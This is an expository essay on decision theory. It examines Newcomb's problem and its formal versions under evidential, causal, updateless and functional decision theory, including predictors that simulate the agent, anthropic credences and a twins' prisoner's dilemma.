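# Formal and informal versions of decision problems with simulated predictors

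## Predictors, decision theories and what a formal version must settle

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. The main theories agree about most ordinary choices, so philosophers tell them apart using stories in which a predictor forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. The predictor can be a person, a machine or a computer program. Newcomb's problem is the best known of these stories. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it.

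Such a story is the informal version of a decision problem. It uses ordinary words and leaves some details open. A formal version states the same problem as a mathematical object, such as a program or a graph, from which one can derive what a given theory recommends. Writing a formal version requires filling in the missing details, and the same theory can recommend different acts under two reasonable ways of doing so.

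### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor examined the agent some time ago and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. Nobody can change the contents now. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right with probability R whichever act the agent takes.

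| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on the agent's choosing it. If the agent one-boxes, the box is full with probability R. If it two-boxes, the box is full with probability 1 − R. So the two values are:

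- one-boxing: R × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

At R = 0.9 this gives $900,000 for one-boxing against $101,000 for two-boxing, and at R = 0.99 it gives $990,000 against $11,000. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) puts the point above which one-boxing comes out ahead at R = 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent chooses after the box has been filled or left empty and cannot change its contents, so the agent uses the same probability, p, that the box is full for both acts. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, and R does not affect the comparison. Decision theorists call this dominance, meaning that one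 act does better than the other in every state that the agent cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that defenders of CDT recommend two-boxing even when the prediction is certain to be accurate, because an agent who took one box would still have had $1,000 more by taking both.

### Policies, and two theories that evaluate them

A variant with two transparent boxes raises a further choice between evaluating acts and evaluating policies. A policy specifies the agent's choice, or the probability of each choice, in every situation it may face. In this variant, the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent sees two full boxes, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both. EDT does so because the agent already knows what is in the second box,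 so its choice is no longer evidence about the contents.

Evaluating policies in advance gives a different result. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 when the million is there, and to take it otherwise, can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. An agent who always takes both can expect 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. The first policy is ex ante optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected payoff judged before the problem begins, taking into account how the predictor responds to the policy.

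Updateless decision theory (UDT) tells an agent to follow the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. It goes back to a forum post, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which describes the agent as a program S and the world as another program that calls S as a subroutine. The agent considers what would logically follow from each possible output of S, in every program that contains S or something equivalent, without first discarding the possibilities that its observations have ruled out. In Dai's original wording, the agent picks an output for one observation at a time. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* shows how this can go wrong with an example in which someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it $10 or $20, but also simulates what it would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An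 agent that picks each answer separately may settle on $10 because it expects its counterpart to say $10, whereas an agent that picks the whole policy takes $20.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or models that algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but whatever one displays for 6288 + 1048, the other will display too. In Newcomb's problem, FDT therefore treats the opaque box as 99% likely to be full if the algorithm outputs "one box" and 99% likely to be empty if it outputs "both". The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, the same figures that EDT reaches by different reasoning. In the transparent variant, FDT recommends leaving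 the $1,000, as UDT does.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws Newcomb's problem as a graph with one node for the agent's decision and another for its decision rule. Arrows run from the rule to the decision and, through the predictor's method, to the prediction. EDT conditions on the decision, which is evidence about the rule and hence about the prediction. CDT intervenes on the decision, which cuts the arrow from the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged. FDT intervenes on the rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

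UDT and FDT each rely on something that nobody has fully worked out. Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies beliefs about what would follow from each output. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a graph of how other things depend on the algorithm's output, and they call finding such graphs perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Both are hard to work out because a deterministic algorithm has only one output on a given input, so asking what would happen if it had another means reasoning from a false mathematical statement. MacDermott and colleagues add that neither theory has a formal definition, which makes the two hard to compare. A formal version of a problem therefore often settles part of what the theory should settle, because whoever draws the graph or chooses the proof system has already decided what depends on the agent's choice.

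### When a story is a test

A story tests two theories against each other only if they recommend different acts in it. Neal requires this of any valid Newcomb problem, and the requirement rules out more candidates than one might expect. There must also be an argument, independent of both theories, that one of the acts is better, because the disagreement alone doesn't show which theory is right.

The argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always leave rich and two-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000. Two-boxers appeal to dominance and reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. The first argument compares different kinds of agents, most of whom face differently filled boxes, while the second compares two acts with the contents of the boxes held fixed. Some causal decision theorists accept much of the argument for one-boxing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,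 they agree that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, but maintain that the act of one-boxing is still irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that one can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. For example, a predictor could pay only agents who decide by picking the alphabetically first act. They answer that Newcomb's problem is fair because its predictor responds to the predicted act, not to how the agent arrives at it. The same dispute arises in the transparent variant. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay on their paper, holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice there even though most people who do so end up with $1,000. No formal version will settle that argument, but one can show whether it still applies once the details are filled in.

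### What the story leaves open

Newcomb's story does not specify how the predictor works. Yudkowsky and Soares allow a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. Neal describes a much more mundane predictor that sorts people into categories and looks up what most people in each category have done. With the right data, both methods could reach the same modest accuracy, and EDT and CDT would give their usual answers, but FDT might not. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a merely statistical correlation makes one thing depend on an algorithm's output, so it seems FDT should recommend two-boxing against a predictor that only consults a table of categories. A full simulation raises a different difficulty, because the agent may be unsure whether it is the original or the simulated copy.

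What the agent knows about the predictor's method also matters. Neal discusses an example from other writers in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before deciding that the opaque box is empty. Given what she knows, one-boxing brings her $0 and two-boxing $1,000, so EDT agrees with CDT and the case no longer distinguishes them. To exclude such cases, Neal requires that nothing the agent knows, including how its own deliberation is going, should change its probability that the prediction is correct, given the act it chooses.

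That condition becomes doubtful if the agent can work out the prediction by reasoning. An agent with enough computing power might run the predictor's procedure and learn the prediction before choosing. It would then be in much the same position as someone looking into a transparent box, even though the box is opaque in the story. This case is called Agent Simulates Predictor.

The story also doesn't specify what happens if the predictor reaches no prediction. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a forum post with two formal versions, the predictor searches for a proof that the agent will take one box or a proof that it will take both, and leaves out the million if it finds neither. An agent that would have taken one box can lose the million because its behaviour is hard to prove. In the transparent variant, if the predictor has to forecast the act itself, no forecast can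 be right for an agent that takes one box exactly when the million is missing. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast part of the agent's policy, namely what it would do on seeing a full box.

The bare story also does not cover agents that toss a coin. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal mentions another rule, under which the predictor fills the box with the same probability q that the agent has of one-boxing. The agent's expected payoff is then q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000, and the best policy ex ante is to one-box for certain. But if the predictor fills the box whenever q is at least one half, the best policy is q = 1/2, which has an expected payoff of $1,000,500, slightly more than the $1,000,000 from certain one-boxing. All three rules fit the original story about equally well.

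Finally, the agent needs beliefs about its own choice. EDT uses probabilities conditional on each act, which are undefined for any act the agent is certain it will not take. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an accurate enough description of a deterministic agent assigns probability zero to every act but one. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent that starts out certain it will two-box cannot evaluate one-boxing, so it two-boxes.

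### Formats for formal versions

Writers have used several formats to pin these details down.

- A world program computes the agent's payoff and calls the agent's own program as a subroutine.
- In a proof search, the agent or the predictor goes through the proofs of a formal system, often up to some maximum length, and acts on the first one that has the right form.
- A decision tree lays out choices and chance events as branches and marks the points that the agent cannot tell apart.
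- A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.
- In a game between programs, each player is a program that can reason about the other's code; *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) treats players with limited resources that write proofs about themselves and one another.
- In a repeated environment, the agent meets the predictor many times, and the predictor learns from its past choices or consults its current policy.

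### Proof, consistency and soundness

The proof-search versions use a few terms from logic. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, chosen so that a machine can check whether a given sequence of formulas is a proof. The system proves a statement if a proof of it exists. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless as a guide because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes, every statement can be derived in it. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can prove falsehoods.

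Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard system for the whole numbers. It has axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. Induction says that if a property holds for zero, and holds for the next number whenever it holds for a given number, then it holds for all numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express statements such as "this program outputs 1" and "PA proves that this program outputs 1". If a program halts, PA proves what it outputs, since a proof can list the program's state at each step. Such a proof gets longer as the program runs longer.

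ZFC, the usual axiom system for set theory, is much stronger than PA and suffices for all ordinary mathematics. It proves that PA is sound, so an agent that reasons in ZFC can infer "the program outputs 1" from "PA proves that the program outputs 1", which an agent that reasons in PA cannot do in general. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This applies to ZFC too, so anyone analysing an agent or predictor that searches for proofs in ZFC has to assume, without a proof in ZFC, that ZFC is consistent.

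One party can be a more powerful reasoner than the other either because it has stronger axioms or because it has time for longer searches. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives one of these advantages to each side.

The rule that an implication "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false also causes a good deal of trouble. If a system proves that the agent will not one-box, it also proves both "if the agent one-boxes, it gets nothing" and "if the agent one-boxes, it gets a million".

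### Questions to put to each case

1. Is the prediction still outside the agent's causal reach? If the formal version lets the choice affect the contents of the box, CDT may recommend one-boxing for entirely causal reasons.
2. Do the theories still disagree? They can come to agree because the agent learns too much, as the philosophy student did, or because the predictor now responds to something the agent causes.
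3. Does the payoff still depend only on what the agent chooses? A predictor that searches for proofs may treat two agents differently although both would one-box, if one agent's code is easier to reason about.
4. Is the balance of computing power the same as in the story? "The agent can simulate the predictor" may turn into a longer search, a stronger set of axioms or a higher limit on computing steps, and a party that gains on one of these measures can lose on another.

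## Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs a copy of the agent

CDT's recommendation changes if the predictor works by simulating the agent's thoughts in detail. Whoever is thinking about the boxes might then be the simulation, whose choice causes the million to go into the box or stay out of it. Neal analyses this version in detail, first listing the conditions that a genuine Newcomb problem has to meet. The simulated version arguably breaks one of them.

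### Neal's conditions

Most of the thirteen conditions are uncontroversial. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Participants are people who play once and care only about the money they get. Some take one box and others take both.

The timing of the prediction matters more. The predictor examines each participant, fills the boxes, and only then sends the participant to a room with pencil, paper and ample time to think. Nothing that happens in the room can affect the contents of the opaque box. If participants deliberated before the prediction, their thoughts could influence it, and CDT might favour one-boxing for ordinary causal reasons.

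The predictor must be right equally often about one-boxers and two-boxers, and participants must not know anything that changes how accurate they expect it to be, as the philosophy student did. Neal shows that the first requirement can hold without the second, using an example in which half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can always tell the groups apart and predicts each group's more likely act, so it is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has chosen to one-box with probability 0.8 can infer that the predictor expected one-boxing, so the box is full whichever act the randomising produces. The act then gives that participant no evidence about the box, so EDT no longer provides a reason to leave the $1,000.

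Participants must also believe, on good evidence, that they know the whole set-up apart from the prediction itself.

### Good accuracy from statistics

EDT and CDT already disagree once R exceeds 0.5005, so Neal's category-based predictor doesn't need extraordinary abilities. It might use traits such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether someone has taken a philosophy course. Suppose that 80% of the population falls into a category in which 5% of people one-box, and the other 20% into a category in which 55% do. Predicting the more common choice in each category is correct for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make these rates equal, the predictor can predict one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

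To collect its frequencies, the predictor would have to deceive a sample of people into believing that they already face a proven predictor. Neal thinks this would be expensive and unethical but entirely possible. Participants can reasonably apply the 77% to themselves if, for example, they don't know which category they are in.

Neal defends two-boxing against this predictor, starting from the "smoking lesion", an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. Nearly everyone agrees with CDT that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case. Neal then supposes that the lesion affects which decision rule people use instead of their desires. Next he considers a Newcomb problem in which the predictor finds out whether most of the population would one-box and, if so, fills every participant's box. Two-boxers in that population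 always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so nobody can taunt them for being poorer. Yet each participant still has reason to treat their own choice as evidence of what the majority does. Neal argues that the ordinary category predictor has the same causal structure, in which the choice and the contents of the box share causes that the participant doesn't know and can't alter.

A defender of EDT can resist the argument at more than one step. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes at length, thinks it absurd that a lesion could cause smoking by changing people's decision rule. He also rejects an argument from John Pollock about a gene that explains the predictor's success. Suppose a participant can pay $500 for a test that reveals which variant of the gene they have. Pollock says that anyone who knew the result would take both boxes, whatever it was, so a participant should save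 the $500 and take both boxes now. Ahmed answers that the choice is evidence about the box's contents before the test but not after it, so it can be reasonable to choose differently in the two situations. Neal finds it clearly irrational to pay for information that will lead to the same act either way, but this is an intuition that a convinced one-boxer need not share.

### Why near-perfect accuracy might need a copy

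Statistics of this kind can predict choices only up to a certain accuracy, because a participant's choice might depend on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. Neal argues that to reach an accuracy of, say, 0.9999, the predictor would have to measure the participant's brain and simulate both the brain and the room. He assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On that view, the simulation is also conscious and cannot tell from its thoughts whether it is the original.

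Neal first published the argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006). He says in a footnote that he had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. Scott Aaronson had reached the same conclusion in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*. David Lewis had come close in 1979, when he called simulation the predictive process "par excellence" and imagined testing a replica of himself. But as Neal points out, Lewis didn't go on to ask how he would know that he was not the replica.

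Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes the prediction as "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can make it could predict everything else about you. He imagines a participant who remembers a summer camp, a counselor there and some forbidden candy. The participant counts the letters in three phrases from the memory and takes one box because the total, 27, is odd. A commenter objected that predicting a single choice might require modelling only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that people can base that choice on any memory or feeling they like, so the predictor has to account for all of them. Another commenter doubted that people can draw on any part of their experience at will. Someone also suggested that, if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check who knew and accepted it.

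These objections seem right about most people. Many participants probably follow one of the standard arguments, and a few questions might be enough to predict their choices very well. Whether anyone could reach an accuracy of 0.9999 without simulation depends on how many participants are swayed by incidental things, such as a stray memory or a broken pencil. Neither Neal nor Aaronson offers data on that.

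It is also unclear whether the simulation is physically possible. Quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown state exactly, and nobody knows whether a coarser measurement of the brain would be enough. Neal guesses that a simulation could be conscious and very similar to the original, but would sometimes choose differently. He notes that a participant running as a program on a digital computer would be easy to duplicate, but sets that case aside as a different problem.

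### The calculation

A later forum post whose author hit on the idea independently, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, prompted a discussion that spells out the order of events:

1. The predictor scans the original agent and starts the simulation.
2. The copy faces what looks like Newcomb's problem and chooses.
3. The predictor fills the real box if the copy took one box, and otherwise leaves it empty.
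4. The original faces the real boxes and chooses.

The copy's choice causally determines what is in the box, while the original's choice affects only which boxes the original takes home. While deliberating, an agent doesn't know whether it is the copy or the original. Neal supposes that in either case it wants the original to get as much money as possible. The original's payoff then depends on the agent's act as follows.

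| | Agent is the original; copy took one box | Agent is the original; copy took both | Agent is the copy; original will take one box | Agent is the copy; original will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

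Neal gives the agent credence 1/2 in being the original and 1/2 in being the copy. Whichever it is, the other one makes the same choice with probability R. EDT's values are then:

- one-boxing: R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R)/2 × 1,001,000
- two-boxing: R × 1,000 + (1 − R)/2 × 1,001,000

The last terms cancel, so one-boxing is better by $999,000 × R. EDT therefore one-boxes for any R above zero, and the old threshold of 0.5005 no longer applies. Even if the copy's choice were no evidence about the original's, the agent might still be the copy and control the million directly.

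For CDT, two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is better by $1,000 if the agent is the original but worse by $1,000,000 if the agent is the copy. Weighting these by 1/2 each gives 500,000 − 500 = $499,500 in favour of one-boxing. R doesn't appear because CDT counts only the effects of this one choice. At R = 1/2 the two theories give the same figure, since neither chooser's decision is then evidence about the other's. As R approaches 1, EDT's figure approaches twice CDT's. Neal attributes the factor of two to there being two choosers, the original and the copy, who each contribute $499,500 to the total of $999,000.

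Suppose the gains are the same and the agent has credence c that it is the copy. One-boxing is better when c × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − c) × 1,000, that is, when c is greater than 1/1001, or about 0.1%. So a CDT agent that shares Neal's concern for the original can two-box only if it is almost certain that it is not a copy. Many people told of a predictor that has never been wrong would put the chance of a simulation above 0.1%.

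Neal concludes that the simulated version cannot be used to decide between CDT and EDT, because both recommend one box, but he thinks it weakens the case for EDT. One-boxing is most appealing when the predictor is almost infallible, and if only a simulation can be almost infallible, CDT one-boxes there too. Where accuracy is merely good, he relies on his argument for two-boxing when the predictor uses categories. He draws a similar conclusion about FDT. If the predictor runs a conscious copy, FDT adds nothing to CDT's recommendation. If the predictor uses categories and FDT two-boxes, as it perhaps should, FDT's followers end up as poor as CDT's, and FDT's defenders can no longer use that as an objection to CDT.

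### A predictor that simulates half the time

A predictor that simulates the agent, rather than relying on statistics, can still be only modestly accurate. Neal's 2006 paper mentions a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly after an excellent simulation, which would make R as low as one likes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes another predictor of modest accuracy, which tosses a fair coin. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the copy takes one box. On heads it fills the box with probability 1/2. It is right every time on tails and half the time on heads, so its overall accuracy is 75%. Judged before the problem begins, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × 1,001,000 + 0.75 × 1,000 = $251,000.

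It is now less obvious what credence the agent should have in being the copy. Only the original exists if the coin landed heads, but both the original and the copy exist if it landed tails. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is to determine what probability she should assign to heads when she wakes.

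Halfers say Beauty's probability of heads should be 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once and has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders say 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of her awakenings would follow heads. Neal (2006) sides with the thirders, partly because of a bet. On every awakening, Beauty may accept a bet that pays her $2 if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads. If she always accepts, she loses $3 on heads, when she wakes once, and gains $4 on tails, when she wakes twice, so she comes out ahead in the long run. She would refuse the bet if her probability of heads were 1/2. Neal adds that a halfer who then learns that it is Monday has to raise her probability of heads to 2/3, although the toss is fair and its result has not yet made any difference to her.

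In the predictor's case, halfing gives credence 1/2 to heads and splits the other half evenly between being the original and being the copy. Thirding gives credence 1/3 to each of the three positions the agent could be in.

| | Credence in being the copy | CDT's gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/4 | 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 1,000 = $249,250 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 ≈ $332,667 |

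CDT one-boxes with either credence, since both are far above 1/1001. However, only thirding matches the values calculated in advance. Each run has 1.5 agents on average, and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000, the difference between $750,000 and $251,000.

The two rules disagree if the prize in the opaque box is $2,500 instead of $1 million. Judged in advance, one-boxing is worth $1,875 and two-boxing $1,625. A halfer using CDT calculates the expected gain from one-boxing as 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125 and takes both boxes. A thirder calculates it as 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $167 and takes one.

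With thirding, CDT starts to one-box at the same predictor accuracy as EDT does in the original story. If the prize is again one million and the predictor simulates the agent with probability s and otherwise guesses at random, its accuracy is (1 + s)/2. A thirder's credence in being the copy is s/(1 + s), which is above 1/1001 when s is above 1/1000, or equivalently when accuracy is above 0.5005. The match reflects a general theorem that CDT combined with thirding permits the ex ante optimal policy when all prediction runs through exact copies.

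Neal's category predictor was right 77% of the time, and this one is right 75% of the time. CDT takes both boxes against the first and one box against the second, while EDT makes the same choice against both. So a story that gives only the predictor's accuracy doesn't determine what CDT recommends.

### More than one copy

Neal treats the original and the copy as two agents who will probably choose alike, not as a single agent making a single choice, and shows that this matters if the predictor runs several simulations. Suppose it runs three and follows the majority, and that the original and all three copies one-box with probability p, each randomising separately. The majority one-boxes with probability q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, so the original's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). The best p is about 0.99983, which is worth roughly eight cents more than one-boxing for certain,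 whereas a single agent making a single choice could not gain anything by randomising.

The agents themselves can arrive at the same p. Each has credence 1/4 in being the original and 3/4 in being a copy. A copy's choice matters only if the other two copies split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from one-boxing instead of two-boxing is therefore 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − 1/4 × 1,000, which is zero at the best p. Two-boxing looks better if p rises slightly above that value, and one-boxing looks better if p falls slightly below it, so the agents have reason to keep p there.

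By the same formula, the gain from one-boxing is −$250 at p = 0. If every instance expects the others to take both boxes, no single copy can change the majority, so CDT permits all of them to two-box, and the original gets $1,000. Cooper and colleagues note that CDT can permit several policies in one problem, and here one of them is about as bad as two-boxing in the original story.

Cooper and colleagues also distinguish this argument from FDT's on the grounds that the two agents are separate. An agent in the simulated version influences either the prediction or the original's act, never both, whereas FDT treats both as depending on the choice even when the agent is sure who it is.

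### Objections and replies

The calculations assume that the copy cares about the original's money. The copy never receives any of that money and will probably stop existing soon after it chooses. If it cares only about what happens to itself, nothing it does in the simulation matters to it, so the agent should decide as if it were the original. CDT then takes both boxes again, and EDT takes one. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* acknowledges that its argument may fail in this case.

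Neal replies that such indifference would be bizarre in a copy who thinks almost exactly as the original does and can never be sure of not being the original. He also doubts that it is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about their exact present self would have no reason to care about their own future. His 2006 paper gives a simpler answer, that the participant may have intended all along to give the money to charity. In reply to a comment, Aaronson stipulates that the goal is to maximise what the "you" in the real world earns.

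The charity case avoids the difficulty by changing what the participant wants. In the standard problem, participants care about the money they obtain, and the problem leaves open whether, for a copy, that means the copy's money or the original's. Even slight concern for the original would be enough for CDT to one-box, though. With credence 1/2 in being the copy, CDT one-boxes as long as a copy values a dollar for the original more than a tenth of a cent for itself.

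Another objection is that a simulation might not be conscious, in which case an agent who knows that it is conscious also knows that it is the original. Neal grants this and thinks, though he doesn't argue the point, that someone who holds this view should treat the simulation like a category predictor and take both boxes. An accurate simulation would follow the same reasoning, including the step "I am conscious, so I am the original", and would also take both boxes, so the predictor would leave the real opaque box empty. Cooper and colleagues suggest that consciousness may not matter. If whether to identify with something depends only on how it behaves or functions, the agent should perhaps regard an accurate prediction as a possible location for itself, even if the predictor never ran anything like a mind.

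A cruder simulation could be conscious and notice flaws in its surroundings. It would then know that it was the copy and take one box, while the original, seeing no flaws, would take both and leave with $1,001,000. But the predictor would have been wrong, so a highly accurate predictor cannot work this way.

Some readers object that the argument relies on backward causation. One commenter on the forum post said that a theory which lets a decision affect an earlier prediction is no longer CDT. The argument involves no backward causation, because the copy chooses before the predictor fills the box and the original's choice does not affect the box's contents. Another commenter compared the agent to someone who knows from family lore that they descend from a famous person, but not whether they are the grandchild or the great-grandchild. This is ordinary uncertainty about one's place in a sequence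 of events, and CDT can handle it with probabilities.

The objection that the set-up breaks Newcomb's own conditions is harder to dismiss. Participants are supposed to know the set-up, including that the predictor has already filled the boxes, but an agent who might be the copy doesn't know that the boxes have been filled. Neal concedes that one could disqualify the simulated version for this reason, but says that a Newcomb problem with very high accuracy would then be impossible. If the simulated version is allowed, both theories recommend taking one box.

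CDT recommends one-boxing here only if the agent thinks it might be the copy, choosing before the box is filled. An agent who is sure that the box is already full or empty is sure that it is not the copy, and CDT still recommends that it take both boxes. In Nozick's version, the agent has that certainty. A causal decision theorist who one-boxes because of the copy has therefore changed the problem, and the dispute over what to do when the agent cannot influence the box's contents remains unresolved.

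## A twin who chooses twice: when prediction can be modelled as copying

If a predictor runs a copy of the agent, CDT gives the agent a reason to take one box. But an agent's choice can also be evidence about people who never copied the agent, such as a relative who thinks similarly. Cooper and colleagues ask whether every such problem can be rewritten as one with exact copies, so that CDT would permit the ex ante optimal policy there too. Their main example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

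### The twins

The police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora robbing a bank. Each can cooperate with her sister by refusing to testify, or defect by testifying. Theodora takes a sleeping drug that stops her from forming new memories, and wakes twice to face the choice. She counts as defecting if she testifies on either occasion. Both twins know the rules, and each cares only about her own sentence. The table gives Dorothea's payoff first, and a higher number means a shorter sentence.

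| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Dorothea defects | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns Dorothea 2 more whatever Theodora does. If she is sure that she is Dorothea, CDT tells her to defect.

Dorothea also believes that Theodora reasons much as she does. A dependence function F makes this belief precise. If Dorothea's policy is to cooperate with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate with probability F(p) on each awakening. The function describes what Dorothea's policy tells her about Theodora but doesn't specify why the two are connected. In the first version of the problem, Theodora resembles Dorothea but is more indecisive:

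F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

The probability F(p) that Theodora cooperates on each choice rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when she always cooperates. Theodora's two choices are independent given F(p), so she cooperates both times with probability F(p)². Dorothea gains 3 if Theodora cooperates both times, whatever Dorothea does, and another 2 if Dorothea defects. Her expected payoff is therefore 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p).

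| p | F(p) | Dorothea's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

The payoff is exactly 25/12 at both ends and peaks near p = 0.88. F is almost flat close to p = 1, so Dorothea can defect occasionally without making Theodora much less likely to cooperate.

### A vote of three copies

Suppose that on each awakening Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea, then does what the majority does with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. If each simulation cooperates with probability p, the majority cooperates with probability M = 3p² − 2p³. Theodora then cooperates with probability (5/6)M + (1/6)(1 − M) = 1/6 + (2/3)M, which equals F(p). Nothing in the story suggests that Theodora does this, but her behaviour would be the same if she did.

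Each run of this model contains the real Dorothea and six simulations of her, three on each of two awakenings. Generalised Thirding extends the thirder's answer to Sleeping Beauty by giving each position a credence proportional to the expected number of times the agent occupies it. Dorothea therefore has credence 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea and 6/7 that she is a simulation. A halfer would give the same figures, because the number of instances is the same in every run.

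CDT can now compare the two acts:

1. If Dorothea is herself, cooperating costs her 2.
2. If she is a simulation, her choice affects the majority only if the other two simulations on that awakening disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then changes Theodora's probability of cooperating by 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3.
3. That helps only if Theodora also cooperates on the other awakening, which has probability F(p). The gain is then 3.

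Cooperating as a simulation is thus worth 2p(1 − p) × 2/3 × F(p) × 3 = 4p(1 − p)F(p). Weighting by the credences, the overall gain from cooperating is

(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2 = [24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2] / 7.

The slope of F is 4p(1 − p), so the slope of the expected payoff 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p) is 24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2. CDT's gain is the slope of the expected payoff divided by seven, so Dorothea is indifferent between the acts exactly where her expected payoff is flat, at about p = 0.36 and p = 0.88.

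If Dorothea raises p very slightly, each of the seven instances becomes slightly more likely to cooperate. The chance that two of them change their choice at once is negligible, so the change in the payoff is the sum of seven separate effects. CDT with Generalised Thirding averages the same seven effects, which explains the match.

The same reasoning works for any problem in which exact copies of the agent account for all the dependence. CDT permits a policy if an agent who expects to follow it everywhere else sees no gain in departing from it once. With Generalised Thirding, this holds exactly when no small shift of the policy towards any act would raise the expected payoff to first order. An ex ante optimal policy always meets that condition, so CDT permits it.

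### Permitting the best policy and choosing it

CDT permits three policies in the twins' dilemma. Besides p ≈ 0.88, it permits p ≈ 0.36, which has the lowest expected payoff of all, and p = 0. If Dorothea expects always to defect, she calculates that cooperating once would lower her expected payoff by 2/7, because a lone cooperating simulation never changes a majority. She therefore has no reason to change her policy, although p ≈ 0.88 would give her an expected payoff 0.11 higher. CDT doesn't permit always cooperating, because she would then calculate that defecting once would raise her expected payoff by 2/7.

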